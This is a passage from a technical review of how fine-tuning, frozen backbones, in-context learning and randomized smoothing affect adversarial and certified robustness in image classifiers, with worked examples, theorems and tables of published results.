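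This is only an analogy for fine-tuning, because Pan's network was training on attacked images. But the one-step attack had stopped working by the end of the collapse, so the network was in effect training on clean images. Pan's theory treats the drift as mostly random, though he notes that it has a consistent direction in plain one-step training, which is what he measured here. That is closer to the example above, where clean training steadily adds weight to the weak features.

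How much robustness a model loses when its weights change depends on the direction and size of the change. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) derives a bound for models fine-tuned against one type of attack after another. The average robust loss can rise when the gradients for different attacks point in different directions, when the weights move far, or when the loss surface curves sharply. The paper does not study fine-tuning on clean images, but similar reasoning would help explain why Yamada and Otani preserved more relative robustness to corruptions with smaller learning rates.

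### The evidence from Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues use the same two kinds of feature to explain why robustness rose and then fell in their models. They suggest that fine-tuning first adapts general features from pretraining, which are fairly robust on the new task, and then adds fragile features specific to that task.

Some of their other results fit this explanation. On Caltech256 and on datasets of bird species and dog breeds, robustness fell sharply as clean accuracy gained its last ten points. Robustness changed little on CIFAR-10, which has only ten broad classes, while accuracy gained its last two points. Telling similar birds apart may require fine details that an attacker can easily alter.

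Li and colleagues also tested how well the models coped with changes of style, such as photographs replaced by clip art. Accuracy on the unfamiliar styles rose and then levelled off, instead of falling as accuracy under attack did. This suggests that fine-tuning did not simply make the features worse overall. But they didn't identify which features the models used before and after accuracy under attack peaked, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

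They also offer a linear model, adapted from Tsipras and colleagues, to explain why changing more weights might reduce robustness. It starts with d weak features, each with a weight of 1/d, and fine-tuning adds another 1/d to k of those weights. If η is the mean of each weak feature in the direction of the label, Li and colleagues calculate that 99% accuracy requires

$$\eta \ge \frac{2.33}{\sqrt{d+k}}.$$

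Full fine-tuning, where k = d, would then let the model reach 99% accuracy with weaker features than before. They infer that full fine-tuning makes the model rely on many features that are easy to attack.

The calculation appears to contain a mistake (this is a check made here, not a published correction). It adds the variances as if the k extra weights belonged to k new, independent features. In fact they belong to features that the model already uses, and doubling the weight on a feature multiplies the variance it contributes by four. The total variance is therefore (d + 3k)/d² instead of (d + k)/d², and the condition becomes

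$$\eta \ge 2.33\,\frac{\sqrt{d+3k}}{d+k}.$$

When k = d, this is 2.33/√d, the same as before fine-tuning, because doubling every weight doubles the score without changing its sign, so every prediction stays the same. For k between 0 and d, the model needs slightly stronger features than before. The linear model therefore gives no reason to think that changing more weights makes a network less robust.

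The measurements do not depend on this calculation. Linear probing and full fine-tuning both gave a poor balance of clean and robust accuracy, so that balance has no simple relationship with the number of weights changed.

### Starting with an untrained head

Fine-tuning may also damage a backbone because the new head usually starts with random weights. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analysed this effect in a network with a linear backbone B and a linear head v.

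1. The random head makes large errors on the new task. The backbone's gradient is proportional to these errors, so the backbone receives large updates.
2. The updates change the features only along directions that occur in the training data. In other directions the backbone stays as it was.
3. The head trains at the same time and adapts to the changed features.
4. On inputs unlike the training data, the backbone still produces something close to the old features, which no longer suit the head.

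Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. They proved that if the pretrained features are good enough and full fine-tuning starts from a random head, the error on shifted data stays above a fixed positive level throughout training. This level rises with the head's initial error. Shifted data here means natural inputs from a different source, such as photographs for a model fine-tuned on sketches.

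Kumar and colleagues also measured the distortion in a ResNet-50 fine-tuned to recognise 17 groups of animals. Full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar kinds of image by an average distance of 0.0188, and those of shifted images by 0.0167. When they trained the head first, the distances were only 0.0011 and 0.0009. Average accuracy over ten shifted test sets was 59.3% for full fine-tuning, 66.2% for linear probing and 68.9% for probing followed by fine-tuning.

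*How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (Ren, Bae and colleagues, 2023) gives a rough upper bound on how far the features move. The bound is proportional to the average distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the correct answers when fine-tuning begins. This distance is 0.95 for an untrained head that gives each of ten classes a probability of 10%, and 0.05 for a trained head that gives the right class 95% and divides the rest equally. Training the head first would therefore make the bound about 18 times smaller. An untrained head also changes direction a lot during the first steps, which pulls the features in inconsistent directions.

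The theorem of Kumar and colleagues is about shifted data, not attacks. An attacked photograph looks almost the same as a training photograph, and features that work well on shifted data may still be easy to attack. But large changes to a backbone can also put its robustness to attacks at risk. Feature sensitivity is the largest distance that an allowed attack can move an image's features. If fine-tuning moves the features of every possible input by at most D, feature sensitivity can rise by at most 2D, because the features of the original image and the attacked image can each move by up to D. Keeping D small would therefore limit the damage. However, the limit has to hold for attacked images too, and standard fine-tuning doesn't train on them.

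Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, tested whether methods that limit distortion give better accuracy under attack. They used ordinary, non-robust ResNet-50 backbones and a weak ten-step PGD attack. (The paper prints its size as 2/225, presumably meaning 2/255.)

| New task | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | Probing, then fine-tuning |
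|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| DomainNet sketches | 17.7% | 41.6% | 19.3% |
| Living-17 animals | 23.5% | 15.6% | 21.4% |

Full fine-tuning changed the features most on all three tasks, but it had the lowest robust accuracy only on Living-17. On the sketches it was by far the most robust, even though its clean accuracy was 13 points below linear probing's. These backbones had little robustness to lose, so the experiment can't rule out that distortion harms robust ones. But Nern and colleagues, who did use robust backbones, also got mixed results from training the head first. An untrained head clearly causes avoidable changes to the backbone, but there is little evidence that these changes are the main cause of lost robustness.

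### Weaknesses inherited from ImageNet

Some of a fine-tuned model's vulnerability may come from pretraining. *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness* (Zhang, Sang and colleagues, 2021) compared fine-tuned ResNet-18s that had been pretrained on ImageNet with ResNet-18s trained from scratch. The seven datasets included pet breeds, CIFAR-10 and a simple set of noisy letters made for the paper. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack with ε = 0.5, which is apparently half of one brightness level. The last row is for a backbone adversarially pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on clean images.

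| Training | Pets: clean / robust | CIFAR-10: clean / robust | Letters: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 60.6% / 40.2% | 95.4% / 57.3% | 100% / 99.9% |
| Ordinary pretraining, full fine-tuning | 89.8% / 15.7% | 95.5% / 1.3% | 99.9% / 2.9% |
| Robust pretraining, full fine-tuning | 86.0% / 75.4% | 95.8% / 66.1% | 99.9% / 99.3% |

On CIFAR-10 and the letters, models with ordinary pretraining had almost the same clean accuracy as models trained from scratch but almost none of their robustness. Fine-tuning on clean images can't be the whole reason, because models with a robust backbone stayed robust against this very small attack after the same kind of fine-tuning.

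The difference is less consistent under AutoAttack. On pets, the model trained from scratch had a robust accuracy of 5.6% and the fine-tuned model 1.0%. On flowers, the fine-tuned model was more robust (11.4% against 3.5%), contrary to the paper's statement that fine-tuned models did worse on every test. The model trained from scratch was still far more robust on CIFAR-10 (18.6% against 0.4%) and on the letters (99.7% against 0.0%), so these two datasets provide the best evidence.

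Zhang and colleagues also looked for the source of the weakness using universal perturbations. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes a model's answer on most images it is added to. The team made such patterns for the pretrained ImageNet model and added them to images from the new tasks. The patterns considerably reduced the accuracy of the fine-tuned models but had little effect on models trained from scratch. In a separate test on the letters, a pattern made for the final fine-tuned model also worked on the model during the earliest batches of fine-tuning. Both results suggest that the models inherited these weaknesses from the backbone rather than learning them from the new data.

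Models tended to lose a larger share of their accuracy under attack when the new images differed more from ImageNet. The letters are an extreme case. Zhang and colleagues measured how much a backbone's features change relative to the change in the image. On the letters, this ratio was 367.4 for the ImageNet backbone and 32.9 for a backbone trained on letters.

Li and colleagues, by contrast, attribute the fragile features to fine-tuning. Both explanations can be true, because an ordinary backbone passes on weaknesses and fine-tuning on clean images may add others. A robust backbone passes on fewer weaknesses, so more of the loss of robustness must come from fine-tuning.

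### What changes inside a robust network

If robust training works by discarding fragile features, ordinary fine-tuning could undo it by learning them again. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) supports the premise. It studies toy networks that represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Adversarially trained networks represented fewer features than ordinary ones. On artificial data where the researchers knew which features were fragile, adversarial training dropped exactly those features. No experiment has yet fine-tuned the robust toy networks on clean data to see whether the features return.

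Larger networks may behave differently. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) found that training a vision transformer on corrupted images changed its attention but did not fundamentally change its sparse representations, which describe its activity using a small number of active features. However, the study used corruptions such as blurring rather than attacks, so it tests the idea only indirectly.

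Robustness also seems to depend heavily on a small share of a network's weights. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) used gradients on attacked images to find the 5% of weights that mattered most for robustness in an adversarially fine-tuned model. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 44.41% to 6.23%, while zeroing a random 5% reduced it only to 39.86%. Zeroing the most important weights also reduced clean accuracy from 82.55% to 30.60%, so the model needs them to classify clean images too. Fine-tuning will probably change some of them because they matter for accuracy on the new task.

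The position of the robust layers also matters. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by replacing the layers of the ordinary model step by step with those of a robust, adversarially fine-tuned version. Most of the gain in robustness came from the layer that first encodes the image and from the first attention block. Shafahi and colleagues also found, in a very different network, that the earlier layers are the main source of robustness. Full fine-tuning can change these layers from the first step.

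## What can be proved when the pretrained layers are frozen?

Because linear probing leaves the backbone unchanged, an attack can move the features of any given image exactly as far after the adaptation as before it. Nern and colleagues proved two theorems that apply to this case, for a classifier f(x) = W g(x) with a backbone g and a linear head W. Both theorems use feature sensitivity, which for an image x is

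$$s(x) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2$$

The first theorem puts an upper bound on how much attacks can raise the average loss. The second gives a condition under which no allowed attack can change the model's answer on a particular image.

### A limit on the increase in loss

The first theorem also needs the Lipschitz constant of the loss, C, which is the most the loss can change when no class score changes by more than 1. Nern and colleagues proved that C is 2 for cross-entropy with softmax, the usual loss for classifiers. In that case, with a probability of at least 1 − ρ,

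$$L_{\text{adv}} - L_{\text{clean}} \;\le\; C \cdot \max_i \|W_i\|_2 \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(x_i) \;+\; B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}}.$$

L_clean and L_adv are the expected losses without and with an attack, W_i is the head's row of weights for class i, n is the number of sampled images, and B is the largest value the loss can take. Other losses require other norms of W.

If the attack changes the features by a vector v, the head's score for class i changes by the dot product of W_i and v. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, each score can change by at most the length of the longest row of W times the length of v. The loss can rise by at most C times that amount. Averaging over the sample gives the first term of the bound.

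The second term allows for the sample being unrepresentative. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average. With 10,000 images and ρ = 5%, the term is about 0.014B. The sample can't include images used to train the head, because the inequality requires W to be fixed before sampling.

The bound is very loose in practice. When Nern and colleagues trained a head for Intel Image on their CIFAR-100 backbone, the longest row of head weights had length 3.1 and the average sensitivity was 1.05. Without the sampling term, the bound allows the loss to rise by up to 2 × 3.1 × 1.05 = 6.5, but the measured rise was 0.47, from 0.61 to 1.08. A model that gives all six classes the same probability has a loss of 1.79, so the bound doesn't rule out a model that does much worse than guessing. Across the six combinations of backbone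 and task, the bound was about 12 to 55 times the measured rise. The theorem is more useful for identifying what makes a linear probe fragile (sensitive features and large head weights) than for guaranteeing useful performance.

### A condition for an unchangeable answer

The second theorem is about one image at a time. If the classifier chooses class y for image x, no allowed attack can change that answer as long as

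$$s(x) \;<\; \min_{j \ne y} \frac{f(x)_y - f(x)_j}{\|W_y - W_j\|_2}.$$

The top of the fraction is the margin, the amount by which class y outscores class j. The bottom is the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the head. Together they give the distance in feature space from the image to the boundary between the two classes. If an attack can't move the features that far, it can't move them across the boundary. (The paper also allows s(x) to equal the fraction, but then the two classes could tie.)

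The proof again uses Cauchy–Schwarz. The margin between class y and another class j is the dot product of W_y − W_j with the features. When an attack moves the features by v, the margin changes by the dot product of W_y − W_j with v, so it can't fall by more than the product of the lengths of these two vectors. If that product is smaller than the margin for every other class j, class y keeps the highest score. The theorem guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, so if the classifier was wrong about the clean image, it will still be wrong after the attack.

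For example, suppose a classifier labels a photograph "glacier", with a margin of 3.0 over "mountain", and the rows for the two classes differ by a vector of length 1.5. The features can safely move by up to 3.0 / 1.5 = 2.0. If no allowed attack can move this image's features by more than 1.05, no attack can turn the answer into "mountain". (The average of 1.05 for Intel Image would not be enough to show this, because some images have a higher sensitivity than the average.)

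Now suppose someone else trains a head on the same backbone and gets the same margin, but with rows that differ by a vector of length 4. The features can then move by only 0.75 before the prediction can change. The proof fails, although the photograph may still be robust.

The condition has to be checked for every class, because the class with the second-highest score doesn't always set the tightest limit on movement. With the first head, "street" might be 3.6 points behind "glacier", further behind than "mountain", but have a row that differs from the "glacier" row by a vector of length 4. That would allow a movement of only 3.6/4 = 0.9.

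### Training a better head

Both theorems give a reason to prefer heads with small weights. Nern and colleagues tested this by penalizing large weights when they trained the head. For CIFAR-10 on the CIFAR-100 backbone, the penalty reduced the length of the longest row from 4.4 to 2.1 and the rise in loss under attack from 0.74 to 0.46. The rise in loss was also smaller for four of the other five combinations and stayed at 0.14 for the last.

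However, a smaller rise in loss is weak evidence of greater robustness. Dividing every weight in the head by ten would make the first theorem's bound ten times smaller without changing any predictions on clean or attacked inputs. The limit in the second theorem would stay the same, because the margins and the row differences would shrink by the same factor. The comparison of heads with and without the penalty includes losses but no robust accuracies, so some of the improvement may come only from smaller scores.

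A head will satisfy the second theorem's condition on more images if its margins are large relative to the differences between its rows. Support vector machines, an older kind of linear classifier, use the same principle. A penalty on large weights can help to raise the ratio of margins to row differences, but the penalty's strength should be chosen by that ratio, or by robust accuracy, rather than by the size of the weights alone.

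### Why an attack can't supply the proof

The second theorem works as a certificate only if s(x) is known to be below the limit. Nern and colleagues estimated s(x) with a 20-step PGD attack that pushes the features as far as it can. The estimate is a lower bound, because a better attack might push them further. In the glacier example, PGD might move the features by 1.05 when the true maximum is 2.3, so the measured value would satisfy the condition even though the true value does not.

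Attacks on a backbone before transfer can't by themselves guarantee robustness afterwards, although Nern and colleagues suggest that their results could turn such attacks into guarantees. A condition checked with an attack is only evidence of robustness, much like robust accuracy.

They also report that every image that met the condition withstood a PGD attack on the complete classifier. This is reassuring about their attacks, but it couldn't have refuted the theorem. If the second attack had changed the classifier's answer on one of those images, it would have moved the features further than the first attack did, which would have shown that the first attack was too weak.

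A certificate requires an upper bound on s(x). One such bound can be computed from the backbone's Lipschitz constant, which limits how far the features can move per unit of change in the image. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74. The constant would have to be at most 1.15 to guarantee that the features move by no more than 2.0.

Multiplying the limits of the individual layers gives a valid constant, but usually one far larger than the true maximum. If each of 30 layers can stretch a change by a factor of up to 1.5, the product is about 190,000. The true maximum may be much smaller, because the next layer may hardly stretch a change that the previous layer stretched a lot.

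Another method, interval propagation, works out the range of values that each unit could take under attack, one layer at a time. It tends to overestimate these ranges because it treats the units as independent. For example, if two units both copy an input that lies between −1 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but interval propagation gives a range from −2 to 2. In a deep network, such errors can build up until the bound is useless.

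Nern and colleagues note that computing the exact constant around an image is intractable for general networks, and that certified methods have had trouble scaling to datasets such as ImageNet. The calculation is much easier for networks with built-in Lipschitz limits, but developers have to design them that way from the start.

### Sensitivity on unfamiliar images

When sensitivity was measured with an attack, the condition held for more than half of the test images on one task and for almost none on others.

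| Frozen backbone and attack size | New task | Average sensitivity | Images meeting the condition | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 13.4% | 42.2% |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 10.1% | 56.2% |
| | Intel Image | 1.05 | 26.3% | 56.8% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 0.1% | 15.8% |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 0% | 0% |
| | Intel Image | 2.75 | 56.2% | 85.3% |

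The condition misses many robust images because it assumes that the attack moves the features straight towards the nearest boundary, when the change that moves them furthest may move them in a harmless direction. The shares are also approximate. When Nern and colleagues repeated the test on the CIFAR-100 backbone, they got 11.3%, 4.6% and 27.1%, with the same robust accuracies. They don't explain why the figure for Fashion-MNIST more than halved.

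The sensitivity scores help explain why linear probing worked so badly on some tasks. The ImageNet backbone had an average sensitivity of 1.27 on ImageNet. The score was about twice as high on Intel Image, 12 times as high on CIFAR-10 and 42 times as high on Fashion-MNIST. The weights were the same in every case, so the frozen backbone is less robust on unfamiliar inputs. Adversarial pretraining keeps a backbone's features steady under small changes to the images it trains on, but freezing the backbone can't extend that steadiness to very different images.

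The CIFAR-100 backbone scored 1.0 on its own pretraining images and about the same on CIFAR-10 and Intel Image. These scores can't be compared with the ImageNet backbone's, because the attacks had different sizes and the scale of the features is arbitrary. Multiplying all the features by ten and dividing the head's weights by ten would raise the score tenfold without changing any prediction.

The degraded copies of CIFAR-100 show the same effect with familiar classes. The score rose from 0.835 on the original images to 0.949 with the heaviest noise and 1.195 with the heaviest zoom blur. The blur also reduced robust accuracy more than the noise did.

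Nern and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that included a backbone with ordinary pretraining, which their main experiment lacked. They trained a small network to estimate the orientation of simple shapes, then trained new heads to estimate the shapes' size and position. The average sensitivity was 2.29 after adversarial pretraining, 23.80 after ordinary pretraining and 29.25 for a network with random weights. Attacks also raised the error far less with the adversarially pretrained backbone, relative to the size of the head's weights, even for properties that were not part of the pretraining task.

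The score is useful as an early warning because it needs only unlabelled images from the new task. Nern and colleagues suggest comparing it with the score on the pretraining data. If both scores are similarly low, linear probing is likely to preserve robustness, but if the score on the new task is much higher, it probably won't.

This is only a rough guide, though. Enlarging the CIFAR-10 images to 128 pixels a side instead of 256 lowered the ImageNet backbone's score only from 15.7 to 12.7, but raised robust accuracy from 16% to 57%. The condition held for just 0.2% of the smaller images, so neither it nor the score would have predicted most of the improvement.

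The score is also of little use for predicting robustness after full fine-tuning, which changes the backbone. Full fine-tuning raised the CIFAR-100 backbone's score from 0.98 to 8.93 on CIFAR-10 and lowered the ImageNet backbone's score from 53.2 to 9.0 on Fashion-MNIST. These changes are consistent with the earlier finding that full fine-tuning left the network less robust than linear probing did on CIFAR-10 but more robust on Fashion-MNIST. Both theorems still apply to the fine-tuned network, but only with the sensitivity measured after fine-tuning.

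### Inheritance in a sparse-coding model

The theorems of Nern and colleagues take a backbone's sensitivity as given and don't explain why adversarial pretraining should produce features that remain robust under a new head. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (Xing, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studies this question in a sparse-coding model, where each input mixes a few hidden features from a long list.

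In the model Xing and colleagues study, each input contains about k of d possible features. The network receives a rotated and slightly noisy version of these features. Each unit in its first layer outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, and the second layer adds up the units' outputs. A unit can respond to several features or to just one, in which case they call it "purified".

Suppose one unit responds to both wheels and feathers. A picture containing only wheels switches the unit on, and an attacker can then change its output by adding a trace of feathers too faint to switch on a unit by itself. If the units were purified, so that separate units handled the two features, the feather unit would stay off and the trace would have no effect. An attacker could then exploit only the features already in the picture.

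Purifying the units can greatly reduce how far an attack moves the score. If each of d features has a weight of 1 in the final answer and k of them are present, an attack of Euclidean length ε can change the score by about ε√k when the units are purified, and by up to ε√d when they are so mixed that all of them are on. With ten of 1,000 features present, these changes are 3.2ε and 31.6ε.

Xing and colleagues proved that many networks with mixed units have almost the lowest possible clean loss, so ordinary training need not purify the units. But in a network with almost the lowest possible adversarial loss, only a vanishing share of the units can be mixed. They proved similar results for contrastive pretraining, in which a network learns, without class labels, to tell whether two inputs are versions of the same thing.

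They then froze the first layer and considered training an output layer on clean data for a new task. If the pretrained units are all purified, attacks raise the loss on the new task by an amount of order ε√k, so the robustness carries over. For ordinary pretraining, they proved that some network with the lowest clean loss is much more vulnerable on the new task, but not that ordinary training would end up at that network.

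The result depends on strong assumptions. The new task has to contain the same kind of sparse features, mixed in the same way as during pretraining, and the attacks have to be small. Every unit has to be perfectly purified, whereas the result on adversarial pretraining allows a few exceptions. If the mixing changed between the tasks, a unit that had responded to one feature could respond to several. The result therefore doesn't cover the kind of shift that made the ImageNet backbone so sensitive on Fashion-MNIST.

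Xing and colleagues also tested inheritance in a ResNet-18, using PGD at 8/255. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the network had a clean accuracy of 81.0% and a robust accuracy of 49.5%. When they replaced its last layer and trained the new one on clean CIFAR-10 images, clean accuracy was 84.7% and robust accuracy was 42.9%. Training the new layer on attacked images instead gave 83.6% and 48.4%. A conventionally pretrained network whose last layer was trained on clean images had 95.5% and 0.1%.

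Most of the robustness was therefore in the backbone, but how the head was trained still made a difference of 5.5 points, as expected from the second theorem. The dataset stayed the same, so these figures measure the effect of replacing the head rather than of moving to a new task. Xing and colleagues report similar results on CIFAR-10 after pretraining on CIFAR-100.

### Adapting from examples in the prompt

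A transformer can also adapt to a new task without a new head through in-context learning, where it infers the task from labelled examples that come before an unlabelled query in its input. None of its weights change, so any robustness it has on the new task must come from pretraining.

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025), in *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, analysed a very simple case. Their transformer has one layer of linear attention, which omits the softmax step that ordinary transformers use to weight each part of the input. It trains on two-class tasks. In each task, a different feature equals the label, and the others are only weakly related to it. The examples are clean, and the attacker can change only the query.

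The best weights can be derived exactly. After ordinary pretraining, the model adds up the query's features with equal weight. After adversarial pretraining with a moderate attack size, it weights each feature by how strongly that feature correlated with the label in the examples.

Suppose a query has one strong feature of size 1 and 50 weak features of size 0.05, all supporting the right label, and an attacker can shift each feature by 0.1. If the model gives every feature a weight of 1, the score is 1 + 50 × 0.05 = 3.5, but the attacker can lower it by 51 × 0.1 = 5.1 and so change the answer. If the model instead weights each feature by its size, the score is 1² + 50 × 0.05² = 1.125, and the attacker can lower it by only 0.1 × (1 + 50 × 0.05) = 0.35, which is too little to change the answer.

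If strong features are 20 times as large as weak ones, the ordinary model becomes vulnerable when there are more than about 20 weak features for each strong one, and the adversarially pretrained model when there are more than about 400 (20 squared), ignoring constant factors. When weak features vastly outnumber strong ones, adversarial pretraining can fail completely, because the best weights against even small attacks are zero and the model gives no answer.

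These results are about the average margin under attack. As *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* points out, the average margin doesn't determine robust accuracy, since a few very large margins can keep the average high even when many inputs are misclassified. In tests by Kumano and colleagues on pairs of handwritten digits, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 4% to 72%. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, it raised robust accuracy only from 21% to 34%, which is still below the 50% that always giving the same answer would score. However, the attack was large, at 0.1 on images with values from 0 to 1.

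The Gaussian-mixtures paper studies robust accuracy directly. In each of its tasks, the two classes form bell-shaped clouds of points that are mirror images of each other. The tasks differ only in how the clouds are rotated, which the model has to infer from clean examples.

The best robust classifier for such a task weights each direction by μ/(λ + τ), where μ is the mean in that direction, λ is the variance, and τ is a number that grows with the size of the attack. Suppose one direction has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. Without attacks, τ is 0 and the weights are 1 and 10, so the classifier relies heavily on the second direction, where the signal is small but reliable. This classifier is 92% accurate on clean points but only 1% accurate when an attacker can move each point by 0.51. For that attack, τ is 1 and the best weights are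 0.50 and 0.10. Using them lowers clean accuracy to 85% but raises accuracy under the attack to 69%.

The paper proves that an adversarially pretrained linear transformer can learn to apply this rule to rotations it has never seen. The proof assumes at least one layer for each distinct variance among the directions that carry information about the label. In a test with ten such variances, however, two layers were enough to come close to the lowest possible robust error. Under the theorem's assumptions, the robust error exceeds the lowest possible error by at most a constant times (1/√T + 1/N), where T is the number of pretraining tasks and N is the number of examples in the prompt, so both must grow for the bound to approach zero. Robust prediction also needs more examples than ordinary prediction. In one comparison, ordinary prediction needed a single example to come within a fixed distance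 of its lowest possible error, while robust prediction needed a number proportional to the square root of the dimension.

Models in everyday use are far from meeting these assumptions. They have softmax attention and further processing between the attention layers, and their tasks differ by much more than a rotation. The same paper comes slightly closer to such models by training six-layer softmax transformers on pairs of image classes and testing them on classes left out of training. Adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% on Caltech-256 and from 27.6% to 52.8% on Tiny ImageNet, though 52.8% is barely better than guessing between two classes. The attacker changed a list of numbers summarising each image rather than its pixels, so these figures don't establish robustness to altered images.

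Both sets of proofs also assume that the examples in the prompt are clean, so their guarantees for altered queries don't cover attacks on those examples. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2025) finds that linear transformers and GPT-2-style transformers are both vulnerable to attackers who manipulate the prompt to force a particular output. Adversarial training during pretraining or fine-tuning made them considerably more robust to this attack.

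## Does certified robustness survive fine-tuning?

A certificate applies only to the weights it was computed for, so fine-tuning normally invalidates it, even if the weights barely change. Fine-tuning can preserve how easy the network is to certify, meaning how often a new proof succeeds and how large its radius is. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that being easy to certify is different from being hard to attack. A linear classifier is trivial to certify because a formula gives the distance to its decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny. A network trained on heavily altered images may be hard to fool without anyone being able to prove it.

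### How randomized smoothing works

Most of the evidence concerns randomized smoothing, which turns any classifier into a new one that decides by majority vote. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure for one image.

1. Make some copies of the image and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
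2. Run the original classifier on the copies and note the most common answer, class A.
3. Make many more noisy copies, often 100,000, and count how many of them get the answer A.
4. From this count, calculate a lower limit on p_A, the probability that a noisy copy gets the answer A. The limit has a small chance of being wrong, such as 0.1%.
5. If the limit is above 50%, answer A and calculate the radius. Otherwise, give no answer.

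Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the majority answer can't change if the Euclidean length of the change to the image is less than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here p_B is the probability of the second most common answer. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1.

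With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.25 and 90% of the noisy copies get the same answer, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. If fine-tuning lowers the agreement to 60%, the radius falls to 0.06, even though the majority answer is the same. A radius of 0.25 requires about 84% agreement.

The proof works because moving the image moves its noisy copies with it, and the old and new distributions of copies overlap, so the vote can change only gradually. In the worst case, a change of length d lowers the agreement to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). With σ = 0.25 and a starting agreement of 90%, a change of length 0.2 leaves at least 68%, and the agreement can't fall to 50% until the change reaches 0.32.

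This argument holds however the classifier was trained, so a user can always repeat the procedure after fine-tuning. Its success depends on how well the fine-tuned network classifies noisy images. Ordinary networks do this badly, so people who want certificates usually train on noisy images.

The radius is also small compared with the attacks in the earlier experiments. A change of length 0.25 could alter every value of a CIFAR-10 image by about one brightness level, or a single value by 64 levels. An attack of 8/255 can have a length of up to 1.74. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25 therefore can't be compared directly with robust accuracy at 8/255.

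### Fine-tuning on clean and noisy images

To test how certified robustness transfers, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Transferability for Randomized Smoothing*, pretrained ResNet-152 networks on ImageNet, with images reduced to 32×32 pixels, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. In the table, "noisy" means images with added noise of σ = 0.25, and "mixed" means clean images together with images at several noise levels. The certified accuracies are for a radius of 0.25.

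| Pretraining images | Fine-tuning images | All weights trained: clean / certified accuracy | Only the head trained: clean / certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 97.8% / 10.1% | 94.3% / 10.1% |
| Clean | Noisy | 77.6% / 69.4% | 23.8% / 16.5% |
| Noisy | Clean | 94.4% / 21.6% | 84.8% / 65.9% |
| Noisy | Noisy | 83.1% / 72.6% | 77.9% / 72.6% |
| Mixed | Clean | 98.0% / 71.4% | 96.0% / 67.3% |

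The network that Qiu and colleagues trained only on clean images had a certified accuracy of 10.1% at every radius they tested, up to 1.0. This suggests that it gave nearly all noisy images the same class. A classifier that gives every image the same answer would have a certified accuracy of 10% at any radius, because its answer never changes.

After noisy pretraining, clean fine-tuning of all the weights left a certified accuracy of 21.6%, compared with 65.9% when the backbone was frozen. The two networks had the same pretraining and the same new images, so the 44-point difference comes from the changes to the backbone.

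Adding random noise only during fine-tuning raised certified accuracy from 10.1% to 69.4%, close to the 72.6% achieved with noise in both pretraining and fine-tuning. This is an attractive option because adding noise takes far less computation than adversarial training. But it worked only when the whole network was fine-tuned. Training only a new head on a frozen, conventionally pretrained backbone gave a certified accuracy of just 16.5%.

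With mixed pretraining, fine-tuning on clean images alone still gave a certified accuracy of 71.4%. Training for a single pass over the data gave 65.9%. Mixed pretraining also removes the need for a separate network for each noise level.

The clean accuracy of 98.0%, however, is for the network alone, while the certificates apply to the majority vote. At σ = 0.25, the vote was right on only 85.5% of the test images, so that is the accuracy a user gets with certificates. Measuring accuracy without the vote also makes networks trained only on noisy images look worse than they are. In another experiment with noise in both stages, the network alone was 82.7% accurate, but the vote was 89.7% accurate.

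The paper's results also differ between experiments without explanation. Noise in both stages gave a certified accuracy of 72.6% in one experiment and 78.6% in another. Mixed pretraining followed by clean fine-tuning gave 71.4% in one and 80.1% in another. Qiu and colleagues tried three learning rates for each model and reported the best outcome, without saying how they chose it. The paper is a preprint from a single group, so differences of a few points between its recipes are weak evidence, though the gap between 21.6% and 65.9% is harder to dismiss.

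Their results on four smaller datasets are similar. For comparison, they fine-tuned networks starting from PyTorch's standard ImageNet weights.

| New task | Standard weights, clean fine-tuning: clean / certified | Standard weights, noisy fine-tuning: clean / certified | Mixed pretraining, clean fine-tuning: clean / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 pet breeds | 91.3% / 3.5% | 50.8% / 60.3% | 91.8% / 84.2% |
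| 101 foods | 78.0% / 4.0% | 56.0% / 61.7% | 83.6% / 73.3% |
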